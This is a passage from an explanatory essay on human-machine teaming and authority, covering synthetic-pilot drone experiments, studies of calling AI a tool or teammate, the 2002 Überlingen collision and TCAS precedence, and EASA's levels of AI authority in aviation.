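The crews had a time limit for dealing with each failure. With practice they overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures, and they handled the cyber-attack poorly. An empty display is easy to notice, and the crew can usually get the missing figures by sending a message. A pilot that has misunderstood something may keep sending normal messages, which would explain why experience helped less with the autonomy failures.

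Demir describes two crews on the final mission. In one, all three members sent more messages during every failure, and the crew overcame all three kinds. The other crew sent more messages during the automation failure and solved it, but its navigator sent nothing during the autonomy failure, and its photographer seems not to have noticed the attack.

In *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures* (2024), Harrison, Zhou and colleagues compared low-, medium- and high-performing crews in the same kind of trial. The best crews adapted their communication to the difficulty of the failure. Requests for information were particularly important, which complicates the earlier advice to push information. On a routine flight, a question may mean that somebody forgot to pass something on, but when the pilot fails without any warning, crewmates have to ask questions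 to find out.

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, found that low-performing crews in these trials trusted the supposed software pilot less than other crews did. Distrust may have made those crews perform worse, or watching the pilot fail may have given them good reason to distrust it.

### Coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) offer a method that could catch some of these problems before anyone builds the machine. Three years earlier they had criticised the ten-level scale for neglecting interdependence. *Coactive Design* starts from the ways people and robots will depend on each other and derives the machine's requirements from them. Some dependencies are unavoidable, as when the pilot needs a waypoint from the navigator. Others are soft, in the sense of their earlier paper, as when the photographer reminds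 the navigator of a forgotten waypoint. IHMC (2017), a Florida research institute, uses the same distinction in its definition of interdependence.

The method requires observability, predictability and directability. Observability means that the others can see what a member is doing and what it has understood. If the pilot repeated each waypoint and its limits back to the navigator, she would notice at once that it had misread "haere". Klein and colleagues had already asked for predictability and directability. If the pilot always asked for the camera altitude a minute before the target, the photographer could predict the question and have the answer ready. The photographer directs the pilot by telling it to go back to H-area.

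An earlier work, *How to make automated systems team players*, named observability and directability as the two things to design in from the start. It also observed that many combinations of people and machines perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for an uncommunicative machine. This may have happened in the 2018 experiment, where the software flew much worse than the novices did but its crews' mission scores were not much worse.

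The table below applies the method to one photograph. The steps follow the task as Cooke and colleagues describe it, but some entries in the last two columns are suggestions for a better design.

| Step | Who can do it | Who can support it | What must be visible or adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the next waypoint | Navigator | Pilot can ask; photographer can send a reminder | Visible: name, type, limits and what the pilot has stored. Adjustable: the order of targets |
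| Fly there | Pilot | Navigator can point out a wrong heading | Visible: position, heading and destination. Adjustable: the route |
| Agree on altitude and speed | Pilot and photographer together | Navigator can confirm the limits | Visible: what the camera needs and what the aircraft is doing. Adjustable: both flight settings |
| Take the photograph | Photographer | Pilot can hold the altitude or slow down | Visible: whether the target is in range and for how long. Adjustable: camera settings and time over the target |
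| Report the result | Photographer | Pilot or navigator can ask | Visible: whether the photograph is good. Adjustable: whether to move on or go back |

Only one row has two members in the second column, and most of the negotiation happens there. The software's lack of anticipation also causes the most trouble there, because the photographer may need the altitude before anything prompts the pilot to send it. The last row depends on a single message that is easy to forget. A light on the pilot's console that came on when the photographer saved a good picture would cost very little and work equally well for a software pilot.

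The cyber-attack shows that an entry in the table can still fail. If the crew learns the aircraft's position from the pilot's messages, position is observable only as long as the pilot reports it accurately. The second row therefore needs a separate source, such as a map that gets its data directly from the aircraft.

### A pilot that can hold a conversation

A language model would probably make the template unnecessary, since it can interpret "haere" from context and sort out two interleaved messages. Demir expected in 2019 that better language processing would reduce the need to train people to talk to machines, but he thought the agents would still have to be taught the principles of teamwork.

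An earlier experiment in the series partly supports him. All twenty crews had a human pilot who could type freely, but the researchers told the navigators and photographers in ten crews that the pilot was synthetic. Mission scores were almost identical, at 256 for those ten crews and 259 for the rest. Later analyses, which Demir summarises, found that the ten crews planned less and dealt with targets less efficiently. They also liked the pilot more. So a pilot with full command of English didn't guarantee good coordination, and people's expectations of a machine may have caused part of the trouble. The evidence is shaky, though, because 90 per cent of those told that the pilot was synthetic said afterwards, when asked, that they had at some point suspected it was human. Cooke and colleagues thought the wording of the question had prompted some of these answers.

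There is too little evidence to list which of the old failures survive in language-model agents. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies from 2007 to 2024 in which people worked with fairly autonomous agents. Most dealt with assigning roles and coordinating the work, and few followed how a team formed or improved over time. Yet the clearest weaknesses of the synthetic pilot's crews appeared over several missions, as other crews stopped needing to ask and these did not, so a single session with a fluent agent could miss them. A fair test would put a language model in the same role for five missions or more, count the information it provides unasked, and record what the crew does when the model misunderstands something.

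### Who held authority in the crew

The navigator chose the route, the photographer decided when to take a picture and whether it was good enough, and the software issued every change of heading, speed and altitude. The software was a teammate under the National Academies' definition, at least formally, because it had its own part of the job and the other two crew members depended on it.

The navigator and photographer could change the pilot's decisions only by typing to it. A request to climb or turn back worked only if the software understood it and acted on it, and Cooke and colleagues describe no way for them to take the controls. They had at most a few minutes per target, including the time it took to type a full sentence. In the missions where the software stopped responding, they had no effective power over the aircraft. The experimenters could take over a participant's console, but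 they were not part of the crew.

Each member saw their own console and the messages the others typed. The photographer knew how the picture had turned out, but the pilot had to wait for a message to find out. The people couldn't see how the software had interpreted their instructions, so they had to infer it from the aircraft's behaviour or the next reply.

Nobody had to answer for the outcome. In the all-human trials, crew members could look up each other's scores after a mission, and in the comparison of typing with talking, each member of the best crew received 100 dollars. Otherwise they earned ten dollars an hour, regardless of the quality of the photographs. No commander asked the navigator why the aircraft had flown to a dangerous site, and no investigator had to divide the blame among her, the people who wrote the synthetic pilot's rules, and the laboratory that put the pilot in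 the crew.

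## Experiments on calling the same machine a tool or a teammate

In one of the drone experiments, crews planned less after researchers told them, falsely, that their human pilot was a machine. Other researchers have changed only the label, describing the same machine as a tool to some people and as a teammate or employee to others. Their results bear on Shneiderman's worry that the word "teammate" encourages people to blame the machine for failures.

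### What people read into the word

In *What's in a Name?* (2026), Alexandra Harris-Watson, a psychologist at Purdue University, and two colleagues studied how the label affects acceptance. They expected "teammate" to make people attribute more of a mind to the software, including more agency and more conscious experience. They thought agency, the ability to plan and pursue goals, would make the software seem more useful and reliable. Conscious experience, the capacity for feelings, would make people trust it more, as they would trust someone who cares about them.

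The first study surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at least once a week. Those who saw their AI as a teammate also tended to attribute more agency and experience to it. The survey can't show which came first, because someone who already thinks a chatbot has feelings may call it a teammate for that reason.

Two experiments varied the label in a short scenario that students read about a newcomer joining their team at work. In one, 485 students read about either a person or an AI, and the text called the newcomer a "teammate" or a "support". On a seven-point scale for agency, the AI teammate scored 4.68 and the AI support 4.35. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance and was small compared with the gap between either AI and human newcomers, who scored 5.87. The label had no detectable effect on how much experience students attributed to the AI or on their ratings of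 human newcomers.

"Support" and "teammate" are fairly close in meaning, so the other experiment, with 505 students, compared "teammate" with "tool". This time, the word "teammate" raised both the AI's perceived agency and its perceived experience. The increase in perceived agency raised the AI's perceived usefulness by an estimated 0.10 points, its perceived ease of use by 0.09 and students' willingness to work with it by 0.13. But once the analysis accounted for perceived mind, the label lowered the same three ratings by 0.27, 0.42 and 0.35 points. Because of these opposing effects, two of the three ratings had no significant overall relationship with the label. Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that "teammate" may also make people fear for their jobs, but the negative effect did not appear consistently across their studies.

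The division into routes is less certain than it appears from those figures. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they couldn't assign how much agency each student perceived. A student who likes AI may rate its agency and its usefulness highly whatever the label. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the students, some for misremembering the scenario. If one label made that mistake more likely, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

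Calling an AI a teammate does not always lead people to see it as one. In *Working With AI* (Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, 2026), 150 of the 217 participants left after exclusions imagined a day's work in recruitment or research with an AI system, and the others imagined a human assistant. The scenario presented the AI as either a tool or a teammate, and participants then rated it from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The average rating was 28 when the AI was presented as a tool and 31 when it was presented as a teammate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

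The label had no effect, so Hoffmann and colleagues compared people by how they saw the AI. Those who saw it as more of a teammate reported much more team cohesion, the sense of belonging together and wanting to work towards the same goals. The correlation was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match, partly because the two questionnaires overlap. In one, people answered whether they and the AI formed "a social unit", and in the other, whether they had "a good relationship" with it. The analysis was also exploratory, and its hypotheses differed from those the researchers had registered in advance. They conclude that organisations benefit when staff see AI as a teammate, but their experiment doesn't show how a manager could bring that about.

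### Working with a real language model

In *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate*, Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025) had 778 people work online with a commercial language model rather than just read about one. The task made the person and the model depend on each other. The researchers presented the same model to some people as a tool and to others as a teammate. The teammate group trusted it significantly more and wrote to it in more positive language. Participants' previous experience with AI also predicted how they saw the model.

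This is evidence that the label can affect behaviour, at least how people talk to a machine, and it is better evidence than the vignettes. With so many participants, though, even a small difference can be statistically significant. An earlier study by Flathmann, which Harris-Watson and colleagues cite, found that the label could make people uncomfortable, so the reaction probably depends on the setting.

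Harris-Watson told Hoffa, in *Teammate or tool?*, that research had not yet shown that calling AI a teammate is beneficial. The experiment with 778 people is a partial exception, if greater trust counts as a benefit. But greater trust helps only when the machine is right. A doctor who trusts the sepsis alarm more because the hospital calls it a colleague will do worse when it flags a transfusion reaction as an infection.

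In *Cracking the Case Together*, Breckner, Schönböck and colleagues (2026) studied people who solved a mystery in conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Whether people came to see the model as a tool or more as a colleague did not necessarily affect how well they solved the mystery. Those who saw it as a teammate felt more cohesion and had more collaborative conversations, with more positive emotions. The pleasant conversations may well have led them to see the model as a colleague, rather than the other way around.

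### Blaming an assistant

People can hold a machine partly responsible even when no one calls it a teammate. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked participants to rate the responsibility of a driver and of the car's warning system. Some read about a system that used AI and others about a purely mechanical one. Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the AI system, but not between the driver and the mechanical one, although they regarded both systems as mere tools.

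This fits Christopher Miller's remark that he is more willing to blame a computer than a hammer. It also slightly weakens Shneiderman's case against the word "teammate". If people blame an AI system even when they think of it as a tool, avoiding the word won't return all the responsibility to its users.

Newer experiments seem at first to point the other way. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios about a two-member team that processes bank loans and makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and the scenario left it unclear which member was at fault. Across four studies, about 1,800 participants rated a human member's responsibility from 0 to 100.

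People held the human more responsible when the other team member was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 points, when participants imagined themselves in the job, to 14, when they judged someone else in a more harmful case. These differences equal 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary), which is a small to fairly large effect. In the study that included both perspectives, participants assigned themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they assigned others, but an AI partner raised the human's responsibility by about the same amount in both cases.

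Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to autonomy. In their account, people think of an AI as working within limits set by others, so they see the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. Differences in how much of a mind people attributed to the AI did not explain the result. All four studies involved bank loans, and the researchers did not preregister them, which would have meant committing publicly to their analyses beforehand.

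The two sets of findings are compatible because they compare AI with different things. Longin and colleagues compared it with a mechanical device, and Nyilasy and colleagues compared it with a human colleague. People may blame an AI system more than a buzzer and less than a person. Neither team varied the role name while keeping the AI the same, so neither tested Shneiderman's worry. Harris-Watson's experiments give some reason to take it seriously, though. If the word "teammate" makes software seem more capable of pursuing goals, and people blame a party more when it seems free to act, the word could shift some blame from the person to the machine.

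### Checking ALEX-3's work

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Wiles is at Boston University, and her co-authors are at a research institute of the Boston Consulting Group. They recruited managers in human resources and finance, and analysed the results of 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five real job descriptions or budget documents in which the researchers had planted errors.

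All the managers reviewed the same documents, but they were told different things about who had produced them. One group read that an AI tool had produced the drafts. Another read that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee on the manager's team, and the rest read that they came from Alex, a human employee. After the review, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

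Managers could also ask for another reviewer. Nearly all of them did when asking didn't affect their rewards, so the researchers tied the request to reward tickets. A manager who asked after catching fewer than half of the errors gained three tickets, and one who asked after catching more than half lost three.

Across all 813 managers, calling the AI an employee made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. A difference appeared only among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. In the initial survey, 23 per cent of managers had said their firms did this. The table shows the averages under the tool label and the change when the drafts came from ALEX-3.

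| Outcome | All managers: tool label | Change with ALEX-3 | Firms with AI on the chart: tool label | Change with ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for another reviewer at a price | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Accountability assigned to self | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

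Wiles and colleagues think the label matters only where it is credible. A manager whose firm has no AI employees may take ALEX-3's label as a figure of speech, while one who already works with such agents may treat ALEX-3 as she treats them. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from a small part of the sample. If the managers at firms with AI employees returned for the experiment at the same rate as the others, there were only about 60 for each of the three accounts. The researchers also could not randomly assign firms to put AI on their organization charts, and the firms that do are larger and more often in technology or finance. Splitting the managers by firm size, technology industry or daily AI use did not produce the same pattern, which makes those factors less likely explanations.

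The contrast between firms with and without AI on the chart was clearest for requesting another reviewer and reasonably clear for catching errors. It was weaker for accountability, where it was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The three accounts differed in more than a name. Managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the documents themselves, with a tool they had only recently started using. ALEX-3 was described as the manager's subordinate, who had drafted the documents and had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more carefully than a colleague of six months, and feel more responsible for a draft she had produced herself. The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of these details and the word "employee". About a quarter of the managers in the tool group also gave the wrong answer when later asked who had drafted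 the documents, which would have made any effect harder to detect.

Matthew Kropp, one of the co-authors, told Fortune (2026) that the result amounted to people "passing the buck" and making work for somebody else. The extra requests for review may have been more sensible than that, because the average manager in these firms caught well under half of the errors, so asking for help was usually the right choice under the experiment's rules. By the researchers' measure, the ALEX-3 account also made managers' requests match their performance better in these firms than in the others, so some of these managers apparently knew they were checking less well.

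The experiment also allows a rough comparison with the loan scenarios. Across the whole sample, managers assigned themselves about 58 points when the drafts came from ALEX-3 and 56 when they came from the human Alex. This difference is in the direction Nyilasy and colleagues would predict, but it is much smaller than the differences they found and could easily be due to chance. The managers knew they were the final reviewers in both cases, so they may have had less uncertainty to resolve than people reading about an ambiguous mistake at a bank.

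These figures come from a preliminary March 2026 draft. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a later version with a different subtitle dates from July.

### Felt blame and formal accountability

All these experiments measure opinions about blame. When a manager gives the AI 27 points of accountability instead of 19, no one can enforce the extra eight. A firm can't withhold a bonus from ALEX-3, and a court can't fine it. Wiles and colleagues call this gap between felt and enforceable responsibility an "accountability wedge". Studies in which mock jurors judge radiologists come closer to a formal decision, but the verdicts aren't binding either.

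The gap can still cause practical harm. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that one manager told the researchers about an AI agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people at the firm ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The question is useful if it leads someone to examine the software, but less so if everyone stops there, because a person chose Kevin's tasks and another may have approved the work without reading it.

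A label can also shift power without changing anyone's formal rights. Wiles and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control over the decision). A manager reviewing ALEX-3's budget has the same right to reject it as one reviewing a tool's budget. If she checks it less carefully, she signs off on more of the software's errors, and they become the firm's decisions.

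Outside the laboratory, the name usually comes with a way of working, so it is hard to tell which of the two affects people. In interviews reported in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers who treated large language models as tools also tended to limit the model's tasks, review its output and make clear who owned the final decision. One software engineer explained, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision." For this engineer, accountability determined which role the model could have. A firm could adopt the same safeguards and still call the software a teammate. Wiles and colleagues recommend similar safeguards for firms with AI employees: a named person who answers for each agent's work, and minimum standards for reviewing it.

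Their own experiment had no such person. The managers made the final decision on each document and could correct anything in it, but to finish all five they could spend only four minutes on each. They saw a finished draft and a short account of who had produced it. Nobody had to explain a missed error to a superior, and a manager who misjudged the need for another reviewer could lose at most three tickets.

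## Aircraft collision warnings and the European scale of machine authority

Calling ALEX-3 an employee changed how some managers behaved, but it gave the software no power over them. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners does have power over its users, although pilots think of it as a warning system. They have to follow its instructions even when a human air traffic controller is telling them to do the reverse. TCAS gained this clear precedence over controllers after a collision in 2002, in which one crew had obeyed the controller.

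### How TCAS sends two aircraft in opposite directions

Controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS is a backup for when they fail. It works independently of radar on the ground. About once a second, it sends a radio signal, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply automatically with their identity and altitude. TCAS calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay before its reply, and the closing speed from how that distance changes.

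Dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed gives the time left until they are closest. Aircraft 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 700 knots have 36 seconds left. At cruising height, TCAS issues a traffic advisory with about 48 seconds left. The pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and look for the other aircraft, but they don't change course. With about 35 seconds left, if the two aircraft are also too close in height, TCAS issues a resolution advisory such as "climb, climb", but never an instruction to turn.

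TCAS calculates how much height would separate the two aircraft if its own pilot climbed or descended, allowing about five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that leaves more room. The devices on the two aircraft then coordinate without any pilot or controller taking part. If the device on aircraft A picks a climb, it sends a message to aircraft B that rules out passing above A, which leaves B's device with a descent. If both pick a climb at the same moment, the device on the aircraft with the higher identification number switches to a descent.

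The method relies on both crews following their advisories. If one crew ignores its advisory and stays level, the other aircraft still moves away from it. But if one crew does the opposite of its advisory, its aircraft follows the other up or down.

### Fifty seconds near Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona at 36,000 feet. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels at the same height. Their paths crossed at right angles near the German town of Überlingen, on Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich, employed by the Swiss company Skyguide, was responsible for both aircraft.

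The controller was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested. Technicians were working on the radar and telephone systems, and he was also guiding a delayed Aero Lloyd flight on a second radio frequency. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment but couldn't reach him by phone.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, cockpit recordings, radar and the TCAS data from both aircraft. The table combines that account with the timeline in BFU's appendices.

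| Seconds before collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | | | The copilot hands over the controls to go to the lavatory |
| 50 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | The instructor tells the pilot flying to descend | |
| 36 | | The descent begins. TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend". The captain starts down about two seconds later |
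| 33 | | The copilot points out the advisory | |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction to descend | The instructor acknowledges it at once | |
| 22 | | | TCAS: "increase descent". The copilot is back |
| 20 | Reports the other aircraft on the wrong side | | |
| 13 | | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | | Collides at 34,890 feet, still descending | Collides at 34,890 feet, still descending |

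All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display about two and a half minutes before the collision, and the commander said he could see it shortly before the first alarm. With 36 seconds left, they had two conflicting instructions.

Five men were in the cockpit. The copilot, who had no official function on this flight and sat behind the commander, said, "It says 'climb'." The instructor in the right-hand seat answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU considered the instructor the pilot in command, although the airline's documents gave that role to the man on the left, who was flying. The pilot flying pulled back on the control column, and for about three seconds the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed the column forward again.

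The controller had repeated himself only because nobody had acknowledged his first message. He had no display of the TCAS advisories and didn't know that he was contradicting one. To the Tupolev's crew, though, the second message may well have sounded like confirmation from someone who could see the whole situation. He then told them the Boeing was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was on the left. When the Boeing's crew reported their descent, he did not reply.

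The Tupolev would probably have been safer if its crew had followed neither instruction and stayed level at 36,000 feet. By my rough calculation, if the Boeing had kept descending at the rate it reached before the second advisory, it would have been about 700 feet below that altitude when the paths crossed, but the Tupolev's descent closed that gap.

### Four views of the cause

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late to ensure the required separation, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. The BFU also found that the international, national and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that Skyguide's management had for years tolerated a single controller working at night. The Tupolev's manual described TCAS as an addition to the controller's instructions, which makes the instructor's decision easier to understand.

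Three governments disagreed with parts of the report, and BFU published their objections. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, thought the findings put too much weight on individuals. It pointed out that Skyguide's centre required fully working radar and communications and a visual conflict warning when only one controller was working, and that the work that night did not meet these requirements. This seems to me the strongest objection, because management could have kept a second controller at the desk hours before the emergency, when people had only seconds to react.

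Russia argued that by 35,500 feet the Tupolev's crew could no longer follow the advisory to climb, because the controller had told them that the conflicting aircraft was above them. That helps explain why they kept descending, but they had barely left 36,000 feet when they received the first "climb" advisory. Russia also argued that the Boeing's pilots, who could hear the controller on the same frequency, could have avoided the collision. To do so, they would have had to ignore their own advisory and assume that the Tupolev's crew would ignore theirs. If the Tupolev had then climbed, both aircraft could have been climbing towards the same point.

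Switzerland wanted a third immediate cause added because the Tupolev had descended below the 35,000 feet the controller had assigned. At the moment of collision, it was 110 feet below that level and so was no longer following either instruction. If it had levelled off at exactly 35,000 feet, the aircraft might have narrowly missed each other. More importantly for how TCAS should be used, Switzerland also pointed to simulations showing that the first pair of advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

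### Why the machine outranks the controller

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, differently because the rules were ambiguous. It quoted BFU's view that the only correct response to a TCAS resolution advisory is to follow it. A crew may have to depart from a controller's instruction to do so.

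In November 2003, ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. During that time, the controller is also not responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre, so the rule limits the controller's accountability as well as authority.

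Giving TCAS precedence over a controller makes sense even if its general judgment is no better. The controller knows where the aircraft are going and can turn them as well as change their height. But the controller's instruction takes several seconds to say, and only the two TCAS devices have coordinated which aircraft will climb. A fixed order of precedence also lets each crew predict what the other will do, which it couldn't if crews chose whichever instruction seemed more sensible each time.

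Engineers also changed the warning system. The version in use in 2002 could reverse its advisories if one crew flew the wrong way, but its logic did not detect the situation at Überlingen, where both aircraft were descending at almost the same height. Version 7.1 later corrected this. On some newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre while the pilots watch, and they can disconnect it.

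### The near miss in Japan

A very similar conflict had happened 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people between them approached each other over Japan. One was a Boeing 747 climbing after take-off, and the other was a DC-10 in level flight. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number. When his supervisor tried to correct the mistake, she used a flight number that belonged to neither aircraft.

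The 747's captain had begun to descend when TCAS issued an instruction to climb, but he continued descending. The DC-10's crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend, so both aircraft were going down. At the last moment, the 747's captain saw the other aircraft and dived beneath it. The manoeuvre injured about 100 people in his cabin, but the aircraft missed each other, by a distance investigators estimated at a little over 100 metres.

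The trainee made a slip, and the intended instruction would have agreed with TCAS. The Zurich controller gave the instruction he intended, and sending the Tupolev down would have separated the two aircraft if he had done it earlier. But TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the other aircraft to descend. Neither controller could see what TCAS had instructed.

Japanese investigators published their report in July 2002, days after Überlingen, and asked for international rules to make clear that TCAS advisories come first. In the near miss they investigated, a crew had received contradictory instructions and followed the controller's, but ICAO had not yet changed the rules in response.

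### Who answered in court

Japanese prosecutors charged the trainee and his supervisor with professional negligence causing injury. A district court acquitted them in 2006, but a higher court reversed the verdict in 2008 and gave both suspended prison sentences. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010. The majority thought the captain's decision to keep descending had not broken the link between the controllers' mistake and the injuries, because the mistaken instruction had strongly influenced his decision.

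The controller could not stand trial for the Überlingen collision because a man who had lost his wife and two children in it killed him in 2004. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted, all managers, received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth was fined. Families of the victims also sued the makers of the TCAS equipment, and Spanish courts ordered the companies to pay damages.

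The Swiss verdict fits the evidence about management better than convicting only the controller would have. In Japan, the two people who handled the traffic received the criminal penalty, although nothing they could have done that afternoon would have fixed the confusion over which instruction pilots should follow.

These cases only partly support the idea that a machine can outrank a person while people answer for the result. In 2001 and 2002, international rules did not yet clearly put TCAS above the controller, so it is hard to say that the machine outranked anyone when the two crews followed the controller instead. The courts also punished mistakes by people and organisations, and nobody went to prison for a decision made by TCAS.

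The rule since 2003 fits the idea much better. When TCAS issues an advisory, it decides whether the aircraft should climb or descend, and the pilot carries out that decision. The pilot can refuse on safety grounds but has only a few seconds to act, and the controller cannot change the advisory. The crew can see the other aircraft's relative height and hear the instruction, but the controller usually learns of the advisory only when a pilot reports it. If something goes wrong, investigators and courts can question the pilots, controller, managers and manufacturer, but not the device.

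ICAO has authority over the general rule that TCAS applies, but nobody at ICAO decides that this Tupolev should climb and this Boeing should descend. TCAS issues that decision, and in that limited sense it has authority over both crews, even though people gave it that authority and can take it away.

### Six degrees of authority in European aviation

Regulators are now trying to decide in advance how much authority newer machines should have. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI systems into three levels, each with two sublevels, in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, a guide for companies seeking approval for machine learning in aviation. Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, the EASA scale explicitly covers human oversight and accountability.

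| Level | Who decides | Who can override the system | What authority the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | The user, with help in taking in information | The user, by ignoring it | All decisions and actions |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | The user, with help in choosing a decision or action | The user, by ignoring it | All decisions and actions |
| 2A: cooperation | The user, or the system within tasks set in advance | The user, at any time | Direction, oversight and override |
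| 2B: collaboration | The user or the system, with tasks that can change during the work | The user, at any time | Direction, oversight and override |
| 3A: advanced automation with a human safeguard | The system | A person monitoring from a distance | Monitoring and the power to step in |
| 3B: advanced automation without supervision | The system | No user | None during the operation |

At Level 1, the user makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can also select and carry out actions. A cooperating system at Level 2A helps the user reach the user's own goal and reports what it is doing. For example, a pilot might choose a different runway and leave the system to enter the new route. The paper doesn't require the user and the system to share an understanding of the situation, and communication between them isn't central.

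A collaborating system at 2B works with the user towards a shared goal, and the two can change their plan and reassign tasks as they go. In EASA's example of a descent, the system manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim. The paper specifies that either can do a given task, but not both at once, and that the pilot does not interfere with the throttles. The pilot can still override the system at any time. A manufacturer would have to make clear when taking back the throttles is a legitimate override and when it disrupts the agreed division of work.

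EASA uses the phrase "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading, but notes that an AI system has only a representation of the situation. Issue 02 applies the term "human-AI teaming" to all of Level 2, including systems at 2A that share much less with the user than a human teammate would.

In more recent descriptions, the agency calls Level 2 "cooperation or collaboration". According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on the latest draft, "teaming" now applies only to 2B. That would bring the term closer to what researchers usually expect of a teammate.

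Accountability changes less than authority through Level 2. The user remains accountable for the operation, and EASA considers the existing arrangements unaffected. At Level 3, the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions, and Issue 02 leaves open what this would mean for accountability.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans can override the system at sublevel 3A but not at 3B. The latest draft complicates this slightly. The unofficial essay describes two forms of oversight at Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system imitates the human supervisor. Delegated oversight could stop a dangerous action when no person is watching, but somebody would still have to answer for it if the supervising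 system failed.

### Placing TCAS and a cockpit assistant

FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit assistant proposed by the company Kairós Aeroespacial, helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. If a passenger fell ill over the Atlantic, the assistant might compare the flying time, weather and medical care for two airports, and the pilots would choose one and fly there. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* quotes Kairós as saying, "The pilot remains the decision-maker". On that description it belongs at 1B, although a function that only displays the weather would fit 1A.

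Even so, the level doesn't determine how much influence the assistant has. If the assistant leaves out a third airport with a suitable hospital, two busy pilots may never think of it. Kairós intends to make the reasoning traceable for the crew, which would help them notice a bad comparison but perhaps not a missing option. FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists selected from 50 entries in a competition at EASA's conference in September 2026, but being a finalist isn't evidence of how it performs on a real flight.

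TCAS is harder to classify. Strictly speaking, it falls outside the scale, because Issue 02 covers machine learning and people wrote TCAS's rules explicitly. If EASA classified it anyway, the ordinary version would look like 1B, because it recommends an action and the pilot carries it out. But Level 1 assumes that the user makes the decision, while the ICAO rule requires the pilot to follow the machine's. The version that flies the manoeuvre through the autopilot looks like 2A, because the pilot can disconnect it. The pilot has the same duty to follow the advisory in both versions, so automating the manoeuvre changes the level without changing who is supposed to decide.

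The scale also compares the system only with its end user. When a pilot follows TCAS, the machine takes precedence over a controller who may be hundreds of kilometres away and isn't using it. A hospital could have a similar problem if software's advice to a nurse took precedence over a doctor's instruction. Comparing the software only with the nurse would miss the doctor's loss of authority.

The power to override a machine isn't always a safeguard. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew went against TCAS's instruction, and the result was worse than if they had obeyed it or stayed level. Once two machines have coordinated their actions, a person who overrides one can make the other's action dangerous. Being able to override at any time is most useful when the user can see what else depends on the action and has time to choose something better.

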